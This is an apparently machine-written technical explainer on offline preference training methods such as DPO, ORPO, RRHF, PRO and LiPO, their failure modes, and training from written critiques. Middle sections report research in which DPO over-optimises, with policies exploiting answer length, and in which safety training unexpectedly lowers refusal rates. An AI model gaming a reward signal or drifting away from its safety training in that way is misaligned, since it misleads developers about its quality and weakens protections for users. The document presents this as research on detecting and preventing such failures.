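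Dropping the reference model saves 70 to 140 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), but DPO can free the same memory while still using the reference model. It needs only two numbers from that model for each stored pair, and they never change, so a developer can compute them once and then unload the model. *SimPO* acknowledges this in a footnote and adds that it isn't standard practice.

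SimPO has no reference model, so nothing in its loss keeps the policy close to its starting point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that SimPO can drift or collapse more easily than DPO in aggressive training, though it gives no measurements.

*ORPO* (2024) guards against drift with an imitation term, much as SLiC-HF does. It adds the supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer to a comparison of odds:

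$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log \frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)$$

*RainbowPO* (2024) explains that p is the exponential of the average log-probability, in effect a typical probability per token. It is 0.22 for the 14-token answer and 0.08 for the 10-token answer. The odds are 0.29 and 0.09, and the comparison term is 0.27 before weighting. Because the loss includes imitation, a developer can apply ORPO to a pre-trained model and combine supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage.

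### The probability of a ranking

Labellers often rank several answers at once, and a reward model can rank as many as a developer cares to sample. The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry formula to such lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best answer from the whole list, then the best of those left, and so on. If s₁ to s_K are the answers' scores in ranked order, the probability of the ranking is

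$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first answer comes top with probability 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72 + 1), or 0.67. The second then beats the third with probability 2.72/3.72, or 0.73. The probability of the whole order is the product of these, about 0.49. With two answers, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. The list version of DPO uses the implicit rewards as scores, and Z(x) cancels from every fraction because all the answers share a prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* derives this version but tests only the pairwise one.

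A ranking contains the same information as all of its pairwise comparisons, since the winners of all three pairs among three answers determine their order. Treating the ranking as pairs or as a list also gives similar losses. In the example, multiplying the three pairwise probabilities as if the comparisons were independent gives 0.47 instead of 0.49. If list methods do better, it must be for other reasons. A longer list gives the policy more answers to each prompt, a list loss can give more weight to mistakes near the top, and labels on a scale can record how much better one answer is than another. A fair test of a list loss therefore has to compare it with a pairwise loss that uses all the pairs from the same list.

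### RRHF and PRO

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, score each answer by its average log-probability, p, and penalise every pair in the wrong order:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RRHF}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j) \;-\; \log \pi(y_{\text{best}} \mid x)$$

Here r is the reward or human rating that sets the desired order. If three answers, from best to worst, have averages of −1.5, −1.2 and −2.0, only the first two are out of order, and the ranking loss is the difference between them, 0.3. The loss has no margin, so a pair stops contributing as soon as its order is right. The final term trains the model to imitate the best answer.

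The team trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and Alpaca models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. For each prompt, they took four answers from the initial model and two from the dataset, and ranked all six with a reward model. Alpaca's average reward rose from −1.18 to −1.03. Without the ranking loss it reached only −1.14, so most of the gain came from learning which answers were worse rather than from copying the best one.

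That test shows that learning from rankings works better than imitation, but not whether lists work better than pairs. Training on just the two dataset answers gave a reward of −1.31, lower than Alpaca's starting reward, but those answers were also poorer than Alpaca's own. Across the offline runs, the final reward was close to the average reward of the best answer in each training list, which suggests answer quality explains much of the difference.

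RRHF has no KL penalty because the answers are fixed before training begins. Sampling from the current policy during training instead raised the reward to 0.34 and led the model to produce friendly but meaningless replies. A small KL penalty brought the reward back to −0.86 and restored sensible text.

*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) applies the Plackett-Luce formula to the policy's average log-probabilities and adds an imitation loss on the top answer. The method, PRO, also uses score gaps from a reward model to soften the penalty on answers nearly as good as the preferred one.

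They trained LLaMA-7B on the same kind of dialogue data, first with the original pairs and then with a third answer from Alpaca or ChatGPT. A reward model ordered the longer lists, and a separate one scored the results on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Training method | Original pairs | Third answer from Alpaca | Third answer from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the top answer | 48.8 | 57.7 | 63.8 |
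| DPO | 52.8 | 59.3 | 64.1 |
| PRO | 55.4 | 58.7 | 68.0 |
| PRO, first choice only | – | 58.1 | 67.8 |

The last row gives the most direct evidence on rankings. It keeps the training step that picks the best answer from the whole list but drops the later steps that rank the rest. This lowers the score by 0.6 points in one case and 0.2 in the other, but the tables give no spread between runs, so either difference could be noise. By contrast, replacing Alpaca's answer with ChatGPT's raised PRO's score by more than nine points and the score for imitation alone by six.

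Longer lists, up to five answers, generally helped. Adding answers from ChatGPT brought steady gains, while adding answers from Alpaca brought limited improvement. Mixing answers from weaker and stronger models also worked well, which Song and colleagues attribute to the variety of bad examples.

Their experiments also show that a loss without a reference model can depend heavily on its safeguards. On the lists with Alpaca's answers, removing either the imitation term or the softened penalties alone made little difference to the reward. Removing both cut the reward from 58.7 to 32.3, and the generated text lost nearly all its overlap with the reference answers.

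### LiPO's comparison of list losses

In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) ran the fairer test by training every method on the same lists. They treat preference training as a case of learning to rank, the field that developed methods for ordering search results. Answers replace documents, and their implicit rewards replace relevance scores, so many of that field's losses can be used for preference training.

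One concern with the Plackett-Luce loss is that it uses only the order. Labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 produce the same loss as 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, although the second list is nearly a tie. The team's preferred method, LiPO-λ, is the DPO loss summed over all pairs with a weight on each:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\big| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

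ψ is an answer's label and τ is its current position when the policy's scores order the list. The first factor makes the gap between 0.99 and 0.01 count about 50 times as much as the gap between 0.51 and 0.49. The second makes a pair in positions one and two count about 20 times as much as a pair in positions seven and eight. The positions change during training, so the weight on a pair depends on how the policy currently ranks the other answers.

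A 770-million-parameter T5 model generated eight answers to each prompt, and an 11-billion-parameter model compared all of them to produce the labels. The table shows how often a separate judge, PaLM 2, preferred the trained model's answer to the one used for supervised fine-tuning. The 95% intervals are roughly ±1 point.

| Loss | Reddit summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on each answer's label | 39.9% | 22.0% |
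| Softmax over the list | 58.6% | 28.9% |
| Hinge loss on all pairs (SLiC) | 67.2% | 42.1% |
| DPO loss on all pairs | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| Plackett-Luce | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| Weighted pairs (LiPO-λ) | 68.3% | 47.9% |

Plackett-Luce did no better than DPO trained on all pairs of the same eight answers. Liu and colleagues also label this result PRO, but PRO uses average log-probabilities and an imitation term, so the result applies to the ranking formula, not the complete method.

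The weights helped clearly on dialogue, but on summaries the gain was little more than the margin of error. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, LiPO-λ led DPO by 1.4 points on summaries and 1.0 on dialogue. Human raters favoured it more strongly, and when they chose the best of three summaries from the smaller models, they picked LiPO-λ's 40% of the time, DPO's 19% and Plackett-Luce's 16%. For dialogue, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%.

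Most of the losses performed better with lists of more than two answers, but only LiPO-λ kept improving as the lists grew. Using every pair from a list also worked better than sampling one pair at a time, which is a simple improvement for DPO users who already have ranked data.

Much of LiPO-λ's advantage may come from the graded labels, which a plain ranking lacks. On another dataset, where people had ranked three answers per prompt, LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons, DPO 25.5% and Plackett-Luce 23.5%. The validation set had only 155 prompts, so LiPO-λ led DPO by fewer than three prompts. These tests from 2023 and 2024 support collecting more and better answers per prompt and recording how much they differ in quality, but they give little reason to replace DPO on all pairs with a Plackett-Luce loss.

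### What is left to choose

Training on stored pairs or lists needs no critic, no generation during training and no reward model in memory, which can save a lot of time. Yuan and colleagues spent four to six hours generating answers on eight GPUs and another four to six hours training on them, while their online version took about 30 hours.

Methods that train directly on preferences often still use a reward model. RRHF, PRO, LiPO and the more stable version of SLiC-HF all used one to rank the answers in their main experiments, and SLiC-HF and LiPO also used one to select checkpoints. Errors in the reward model can therefore still affect the policy, even though the policy can't find new ones during training.

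The developer still has to set β. A margin of 0.6 requires log-ratios that are 6 apart when β is 0.1, but only 0.6 apart when β is 1. A smaller β therefore lets the policy move further before the loss on a pair levels off. *Direct Preference Optimization* tried values from 0.05 to 5 in its sentiment experiment but barely tuned β for summarisation. Values don't carry over between methods. SimPO applies β to per-token averages, and its best setting was sometimes as high as 10.

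The number of passes over the data matters because a DPO margin can keep growing after the answers have stopped improving. PRO used two passes and RRHF used three. A developer can't tell from the training loss when to stop, and so needs a separate measure of quality, as in online training.

In the standard DPO recipe, developers sample both answers from the supervised model and have people label them. Many developers instead reuse public comparisons of other models' answers, which is cheaper but carries the risk seen in the SLiC-HF runs. They can also repeat DPO in rounds, sampling new answers from the latest policy each time.

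The reference model is usually the supervised model that generated the answers in the pairs. No such model was available for the Anthropic dialogues, so the DPO team first fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the preferred answers and used it as both reference and starting point. This brings the reference model closer to the text in the dataset. The choice of reference affects every implicit reward. If the reference log-probabilities in the worked pair were −22 and −23 instead of −20 and −18, the same policy would have a margin of 0.3 and a loss of 0.554, and its preferred answer would count as having become more probable.

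## How offline preference training goes wrong

In DPO training, the loss can fall smoothly while the model gets worse, because the loss does not determine the probabilities of answers outside the dataset.

### A counter-example with three answers

Xu and colleagues give a very small case. A prompt has three possible answers, to which the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The dataset holds a single pair, in which the first answer beat the second. If the policy gives those two answers probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is

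$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss is zero whenever the probability of answer b is zero and that of answer a is not. A policy that gives the three answers probabilities of 1, 0 and 0 is therefore optimal, but so is one with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9, which gives the unlabelled third answer 90% of the time. RLHF can't produce the second policy, because the reference model never gives the third answer and the KL penalty for a policy that does is infinite.

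Xu and colleagues conclude that every policy RLHF can find also minimises the DPO loss, but that DPO has other solutions that RLHF cannot find. The claim about other solutions depends on a model giving some answer zero probability. Language models normally give every possible answer some probability, and the derivation of DPO requires them to.

Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. A policy with probabilities 0.1, 0 and 0.9 still brings the DPO loss to zero, but now RLHF can reach it too. With β at 0.1, the reward model only has to score the third answer 0.37 above the first, which the single labelled pair allows. More generally, the implicit reward of any DPO solution fits the labels as well as any other reward does, and exact RLHF on that reward produces the same policy. So when the reference policy gives every answer some probability, the two methods have the same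 set of possible solutions.

RLHF and DPO still differ in which solution they are likely to find, because only RLHF applies its KL penalty to answers outside the dataset. If the reward model scores the third answer the same as the first, exact RLHF gives the three answers probabilities of 0.82, 0 and 0.18. With DPO, the third answer's probability depends on side effects of the updates to the other two.

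Xu and colleagues also ran a test in which no answer started with zero probability, using small networks with eight prompts and eight possible answers. DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the dataset from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also overrated some of the missing answers, but PPO kept their probabilities low and found the best policy. The test is tiny, but it shows that the problem can occur even when every answer is possible.

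Contradictory labels constrain the policy even less. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, consider a dataset in which the first answer beats the second once and loses to it once. If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability, any policy that also does so minimises the loss. The loss is the same whether the policy gives each answer a probability of 0.5, or gives each 0.01 and puts the remaining 0.98 on a third answer outside the dataset. Real datasets have far more possible answers than labelled pairs, so this lack of constraint is hard to avoid. In a toy experiment with one labelled pair of short sequences, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the dataset.

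### Preferring "No" to "Never"

In language models, this freedom shows up as likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answer loses probability even though the loss falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studied a simple case, training on one prompt with one-token answers. Each prompt asks whether the model would make a certain statement. After a round of supervised fine-tuning, the team trained each model with DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt. They repeated this with ten prompts and excluded runs in which the loss ever rose.

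| Model | Preferred and rejected tokens | Largest fall in the preferred token's probability | Some of the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 0.96 to 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

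Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the probability moves to answers as good as the preferred one, such as "yes" instead of "Yes", and catastrophic when it moves to much worse answers. The catastrophic cases came from pairs of answers with similar meanings.

The table gives the largest fall between any two steps, and some of these falls were temporary, so the effect looks more lasting than it was. In the OLMo-1B runs that trained the model to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" had gained 0.40 in probability on average after five steps. By step 25, the token that had gained most was "no" with a space in front of it, which is harmless. In Gemma-2B, "No" ended training 0.84 more probable than it began. The experiment shows that a preference update can push a model towards the opposite answer, but it doesn't show that the model stays there with longer training.

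### Why similar answers cause trouble

This happens because of how a language model scores tokens. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and every token in the vocabulary has its own list. To score a token, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. When the preferred and rejected responses are one token each, a DPO update moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list. This raises the score of every token whose list points in that direction.

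Suppose each word's list has only two numbers, one for negation and one for plainness. "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (3, 0) and "Yes" is (−2, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1), so a step in that direction changes the score of "Never" by −3, "No" by −1 and "Yes" by +3. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, as the loss requires, but only the score of "Yes" rises. The subtraction cancels what "No" and "Never" have in common and leaves mostly a push away from negation.

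Training also changes each token's own list of numbers, which helps the preferred token. Razin and colleagues prove that if training changed only those lists and not the hidden embedding, the preferred token in a one-pair dataset could not lose probability. Their theory assumes each hidden embedding can be adjusted freely, but in a real network they all depend on the same parameters.

For longer answers, the team derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position of the preferred answer, and H_l the same sum for the rejected answer:

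$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

The first term measures how closely the two sums point in the same direction, and the second subtracts the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. If H_w is (3, 1) and H_l is (4, 1), the score is 13 − 10 = 3. If H_l is instead (0, 3), the score is 3 − 10 = −7. A higher score means a greater risk of displacement.

To test the CHES score, the team used it to rank pairs from two public preference datasets, then trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, preferred answers fell further in log-probability in groups with higher scores, while those in the lowest-scoring group became more probable. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement, so two answers can be worded differently and still be a risky pair. Longer rejected answers tend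 to raise the score because they contribute more terms to the sum, so a developer who filters by it needs a version that corrects for length.

### Training a model to refuse, and getting fewer refusals

The most worrying result concerns safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, to refuse more of them. Each model wrote two answers to each of the 450 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench. A judge model marked refusals as preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties.

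After one pass of DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, although nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness at the expense of safety. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Such a pair resembles "No" and "Never", because the loss teaches the model to prefer one way of refusing over another, and probability shifts to answers that comply. Training only on these pairs reduced refusals about as much as training on the full dataset, and so did training only on pairs where neither answer was a refusal.

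The models had written their own training answers, so the failure did not come from using another model's text. A lower learning rate might have preserved more refusals. The team chose the largest rate that still lowered the loss over one pass, and a developer who relied on the training loss to choose settings could easily do the same.

Adding an imitation term prevented the drop. Keeping only the training pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores raised refusal rates more, even though the team had tuned the imitation term's weight for the highest refusal rate. But this filter kept just 5% of the pairs, about 18 of roughly 370. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, and beyond that refusal rates fell again.

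Filtering this heavily suits a narrow goal such as refusal, where a few clear examples can be enough. For general quality, it could discard much of the useful information in the labels. The imitation term keeps the whole dataset, but it also trains the model to imitate every preferred answer, including mediocre ones. For refusal data, a simpler option may be to use the judge's labels to drop pairs that contain two refusals or two non-refusals. Most of the high-scoring pairs were of this kind, so dropping them would probably achieve much of what CHES does. Human-labelled pairs of one clear refusal and one clear non-refusal caused no displacement.

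Razin and colleagues acknowledge that displacement is often harmless in general instruction training. Rafailov and colleagues expect some displacement when the reference model has learned to imitate the preferred answers, because those answers are then close to its most typical output and almost any change to the policy makes them less probable. In their experiments, answer quality rose at first as the preferred answers lost probability, but later fell. A developer therefore can't judge a run by displacement alone and has to check which answers gained probability.

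### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* left open whether its method could over-optimise, and Rafailov and colleagues found that it can. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of β for each. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

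With all three losses, the policy's win rate rose and then fell as it moved further from the reference model. Runs with a small β typically did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model's win rate began to fall almost at once. The largest model over-optimised less, and with IPO it did so little or not at all. The trends were similar with Gemma2-2B and on Anthropic's dialogue data.

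The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also described these win rates well. A simple quadratic in the same distance fitted about equally well, which weakens the evidence for a shared mechanism. The cause may also differ, since direct methods have no separate reward model to exploit.

The policies, especially the smaller models, exploited length among other features. But a version of DPO with a length correction also over-optimised, so longer answers can't be the whole explanation.

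Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly predicted the win rate. Tracking the win rate therefore requires generating and judging answers during the run, which removes some of the simplicity of offline training.

### Most pairs stay in the wrong order

Preference-trained models often give rejected answers higher probability than preferred ones. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* found that most models favored the preferred answer in fewer than 60% of pairs in common datasets. On the AlpacaFarm validation data, Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 42% of pairs correctly by total probability and 54% by average probability per token. Preferred answers are often longer, which lowers their total probability, so the 42% figure is partly an effect of length. Llama 2 Chat, an RLHF model, scored 40% and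 53%, so the problem isn't limited to offline training.

The paper compares these figures with what perfect optimisation would achieve. Write g(π) for the log-probability that a policy π gives to y_w minus the one it gives to y_l. If a share α of labellers prefers y_w to y_l, the ideal policy satisfies

$$g(\pi^*) = g(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

With 70% agreement and β at 0.1, the last term is 8.5, which is enough to reverse the reference model's ranking in the earlier DPO example, where the rejected answer is ahead by 2 in log-probability. For typical values of β, the ideal policy would rank 73 to 99% of the AlpacaFarm pairs correctly, depending on the model and the measure. The actual models' accuracy was 19 to 59 percentage points lower.

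The reference model's mistakes explain much of the shortfall. If it gives the rejected answer a log-probability that is higher than the preferred answer's by c, DPO corrects the order only once the loss on that pair falls below −log σ(βc). With β at 0.1, the loss has to fall from 0.69 to 0.60 when c is 2, to 0.37 when c is 8, and to 0.05 when c is 30. Long answers can easily differ by 30. Meanwhile, the average loss can keep falling because the model widens the gap on pairs it already ranked correctly.

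One experiment used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogues. When the validation loss reached its lowest point, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. Further training corrected more, but by then the model was overfitting.

A model with low ranking accuracy may still write well, and the paper doesn't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, so a model can learn to rank more pairs correctly while its answers get worse. The paper's tentative explanation is that widening the gaps between preferred and rejected answers too far damages writing ability the model acquired in pre-training.

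### The setting of β and the effect of bad labels

A small β lets the policy correct the reference model's mistakes, but also lets it move far enough to over-optimise. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 shrinks the last term in the ideal-policy equation from 8.5 to 0.85, so even perfect training would leave the pair in the worked example in the wrong order. A better reference model eases this trade-off because it has fewer mistakes to correct.

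Wrong labels can have a large influence on DPO because of how it weights pairs. Suppose the policy has learned from other examples to separate good answers from bad ones by an implicit reward of 2. A correctly labelled pair then has a weight of 0.12, while a pair with swapped labels has a weight of 0.88, about seven times as much. The longer training continues, the closer the policy can come to fitting the wrong label. Reward models train with the same weighting, so RLHF has this problem too.

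Many preference pairs are ambiguous but not mislabelled. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* found that the pairs DPO learned easily tended to have clearer preferences. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that a weak or ambiguous pair may be informative even when unsuitable for a loss that widens the gap between the two responses. It uses such pairs as comparisons that point towards a better policy.

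### The shape of the loss and the coverage of the data

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, work out when a low loss does guarantee a good policy. They compare the trained policy π with a target π*, the best policy that the chosen loss and model could recover from perfect preference data. Under their assumptions,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{c}} + \sqrt{\frac{C\epsilon}{c}} + \frac{e^{R}}{2}\cdot\frac{C\epsilon}{c}$$

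Here ε is how far the policy's loss is above the minimum, and c is the curvature of the loss, or how sharply it rises on either side of its lowest point. R bounds the size of the log-probability gaps. C measures coverage and is small when the dataset contains plenty of the answers that π* would give. If π* gives some answer half the time and that answer makes up 1% of the data, the simplest version of the coverage condition requires a C of at least 50. Collecting more pairs reduces ε, but C stays large if those pairs contain only mediocre answers.

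In theory, IPO's squared loss is better than DPO's logistic loss. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, while the logistic loss flattens as the gap widens, so very different policies can have almost the same logistic loss. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on the Reddit summaries with a 770-million-parameter T5 model. DPO peaked after 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while IPO peaked at about the same time and stayed at that level. By the end, DPO had an average gap of 73 and an estimated curvature of 0.00066, compared with 4.7 and 2.0 for IPO.

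When R is 73, the right-hand side of the inequality is so large that the theory can't predict how bad a given run will be, though it can explain why DPO is fragile. IPO can also cause displacement. In the one-token tests of Razin and colleagues, it cut OLMo-1B's probability of "No" from 0.88 to 0.01.

Keeping the reference model also helped. With the squared loss, removing it made the summaries slightly but consistently worse.

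### Attempted repairs in 2025 and 2026

Later papers agree that displacement occurs but disagree on its main cause. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that updates on one pair also change the probabilities of related answers in other pairs. This could displace a preferred answer even when its own pair is well chosen. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) stresses how much DPO depends on the supervised model it starts from, and proposes a bilevel method, in which one optimisation problem is nested inside another.

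*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) also examines the probability that the loss does not constrain. It attributes displacement to the implicit reward not being normalised across unseen answers, and finds that the effect is concentrated in a few outlier tokens. It proposes an extra penalty that acts mostly on unlikely tokens.

Another approach replaces the KL divergence in the objective from which DPO is derived. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) considers alternatives that are each defined by a function of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. It proves that the function must reach its minimum at a ratio of 1 or more to resist displacement, but not that this is sufficient. The paper's own loss, SquaredPO, reduced displacement and over-optimisation while performing about as well as DPO, though the tests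 mainly used one model and one dataset.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) disputes the need to filter out difficult pairs. Its method, MixDPO, keeps them and uses a curriculum that trains on each pair according to its difficulty. With Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, MixDPO beat both DPO with an imitation term and DPOP, an earlier variant with a different added loss term. UltraFeedback is a general preference dataset, so this result doesn't show whether MixDPO would have prevented the lost refusals on SORRY-Bench.

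## Training on written feedback

A written critique can describe an answer that is better than both answers in a preference pair, which only compares the two. For example, a labeller might write that summary A of the beach post "leaves out that this is his first ever date." Methods that learn from critiques differ in how they turn such a remark into a training signal.

### Imitating revised answers

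The most direct approach uses the critique to produce a better summary and trains the policy to imitate it. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* calls this imitation learning from language feedback (ILF). A large model reads the post, summary A and the critique, and writes five revisions. One might begin, "I'm going on my first ever date, to the beach, with a girl I met a few days ago." A judge model picks a revision, and supervised fine-tuning trains the policy to write it from the post alone, so the policy doesn't need a draft summary or a critique at test time.

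The judge answers a yes-or-no question about whether a revision incorporates the feedback. Its score s is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 0.75. In the paper's derivation, each revision then gets a training weight that grows exponentially with its score, much as the exact solution of the RLHF objective favours answers with a high reward:

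$$w_i = \frac{\exp(\kappa s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\kappa s_j)}$$

For scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and κ = 5, the weights are 0.55, 0.33, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.02. The team lets κ go to infinity, which puts all the weight on the best revision. The derivation also treats every revision as equally likely to be sampled, because the true sampling probability is a sum over all possible first drafts and critiques.

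The method needs a model that can follow a critique. In a toy test, GPT-3 models had to remove up to three named offensive words from a sentence and leave the rest unchanged. The 175-billion-parameter model produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, the 6.7-billion-parameter model 8.2%, and the 1-billion-parameter model 1.7%. These models date from 2020 to 2022, and much smaller ones can now revise their answers.

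In the main experiment, one annotator for each of 5,000 Reddit posts compared two model-written summaries, critiqued a third and wrote an ideal summary. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on the revisions and, as a baseline, on the ideal summaries. ILF matched or beat this baseline at every dataset size and kept improving up to the full 5,000 critiques. The baseline was strong, since evaluators preferred the annotators' summaries to the Reddit users' own 72% of the time.

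Using critiques and comparisons together gave the best results. The team trained a reward model on comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the ILF model. Evaluators preferred the selected summaries to the annotators' summaries 50.8% of the time, a higher rate than either kind of feedback achieved alone. The drawback is that the model has to generate 64 summaries for each one it delivers.

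Using the judge to select among the revisions helped only slightly. Evaluators preferred its choice to a random revision 56% of the time, with a standard error of three points, while the longest revision won 65% of the time. The team still recommended the judge because the preference for length is specific to this task. These results suggest that most of ILF's benefit came from revising the outputs rather than selecting among the revisions.

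### Feedback as part of the prompt

Chain of Hindsight, a method from 2023, needs no revisions. It joins stored answers to short verdicts. For example, a training text might contain the beach post, then "Bad:" and summary A, then "Good:" and summary B. The model learns to predict each summary from the text before it. At test time, the developer adds "Good:" after a new post, and the model writes the kind of summary that followed this word in training. The loss has no term that lowers an answer's probability, which removes the main cause of likelihood displacement. But these verdicts contain no more information than a ranking, and the model also learns to write bad summaries when prompted with "Bad:".

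ALT (2024) and Luo and colleagues (2025) replace the fixed phrases with free-form feedback. The model reads the beach post together with "It leaves out that this is his first ever date" and learns to produce summary A, the answer that received the remark. At test time, the developer supplies the remark they want the answer to receive, such as "Accurate, and mentions that this is his first date." Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* as using feedback as a goal in hindsight. Even a poor answer is useful training data, because the model learns which faults go with which remarks. But the developer has to know what to ask for, and may ask for a combination of merits that few training answers had.

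In the first stage of Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model answers a request, criticises its answer using a principle from a list written by people, and revises it. Fine-tuning then trains the model to give the revised answer straight away. For the beach post, a principle might be that a summary should include every essential fact, and the model would have to notice for itself that the first date was missing.

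This saves people from writing a critique of every answer, but it relies on the model to recognise its own mistakes. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the answer. A model's critique can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

| Method | What the model reads in training | What it learns to write | What it reads at test time |
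|---|---|---|---|
| ILF | The post | The chosen revision | The post |
| Chain of Hindsight | The post and the verdicts | Summary A after "Bad:", summary B after "Good:" | The post and "Good:" |
| Free-form conditioning | The post and the critique | Summary A | The post and the hoped-for feedback |
| Constitutional AI, first stage | The request | Its own revised answer | The request |

Tayal and colleagues also describe a form of conditioning in which the model learns to write the revised answer after reading the critique. This teaches it to respond to criticism, which is useful in a conversation but doesn't by itself improve its first answer.

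### Critiques during reinforcement learning

The imitation methods treat the chosen revision as correct even if it isn't, whereas reinforcement learning can score the revision first. In the set-up that Song and colleagues call reinforcement learning from text feedback, the policy makes a first attempt, a larger model criticises it, and the policy tries again given the critique. Ordinary multi-turn training rewards both attempts, which teaches the policy to use critiques. But there is no critic at test time, so only the first attempt counts, and on most tasks this training improved first attempts no more than training without critiques did.

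Their first remedy, self-distillation, updates the policy as if it had written the second attempt in reply to the original prompt. For prompt x, with first attempts y and second attempts y′, the advantage is

$$A_i = R(x, y'_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(x, y_j)$$

If 20% of the first attempts are correct, subtracting their average reward gives a correct revision an advantage of 0.8 and a failed one −0.2. GRPO would normally subtract the average reward of the revisions instead. If critiques are so helpful that 95% of revisions succeed, then with eight revisions there is a 66% chance that all of them are correct. Every advantage would then be zero, and the policy would learn nothing from the critiques.

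The second attempts are off-policy data, because the policy wrote them with a critique in its prompt. Correcting for this with importance weights made training unstable, even with clipping. Omitting the weights biased the updates but gave better results.

The second remedy, feedback modelling, trains the policy to predict the critique as well as to earn reward. Given the beach post and summary A, it would learn to write, "It leaves out that this is his first ever date." It's less obvious why this should improve summaries. According to the paper, rewards are uninformative when success is rare, but every failed attempt comes with a critique. A policy that solves one problem in a thousand needs about a thousand attempts to get one success, and it could learn from about 999 critiques along the way.

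The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with critiques from Qwen3-235B. The table gives results for first attempts, without any critique at test time. The last row gives scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Task | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves puzzles | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
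| Shortest Path puzzles | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix puzzles | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
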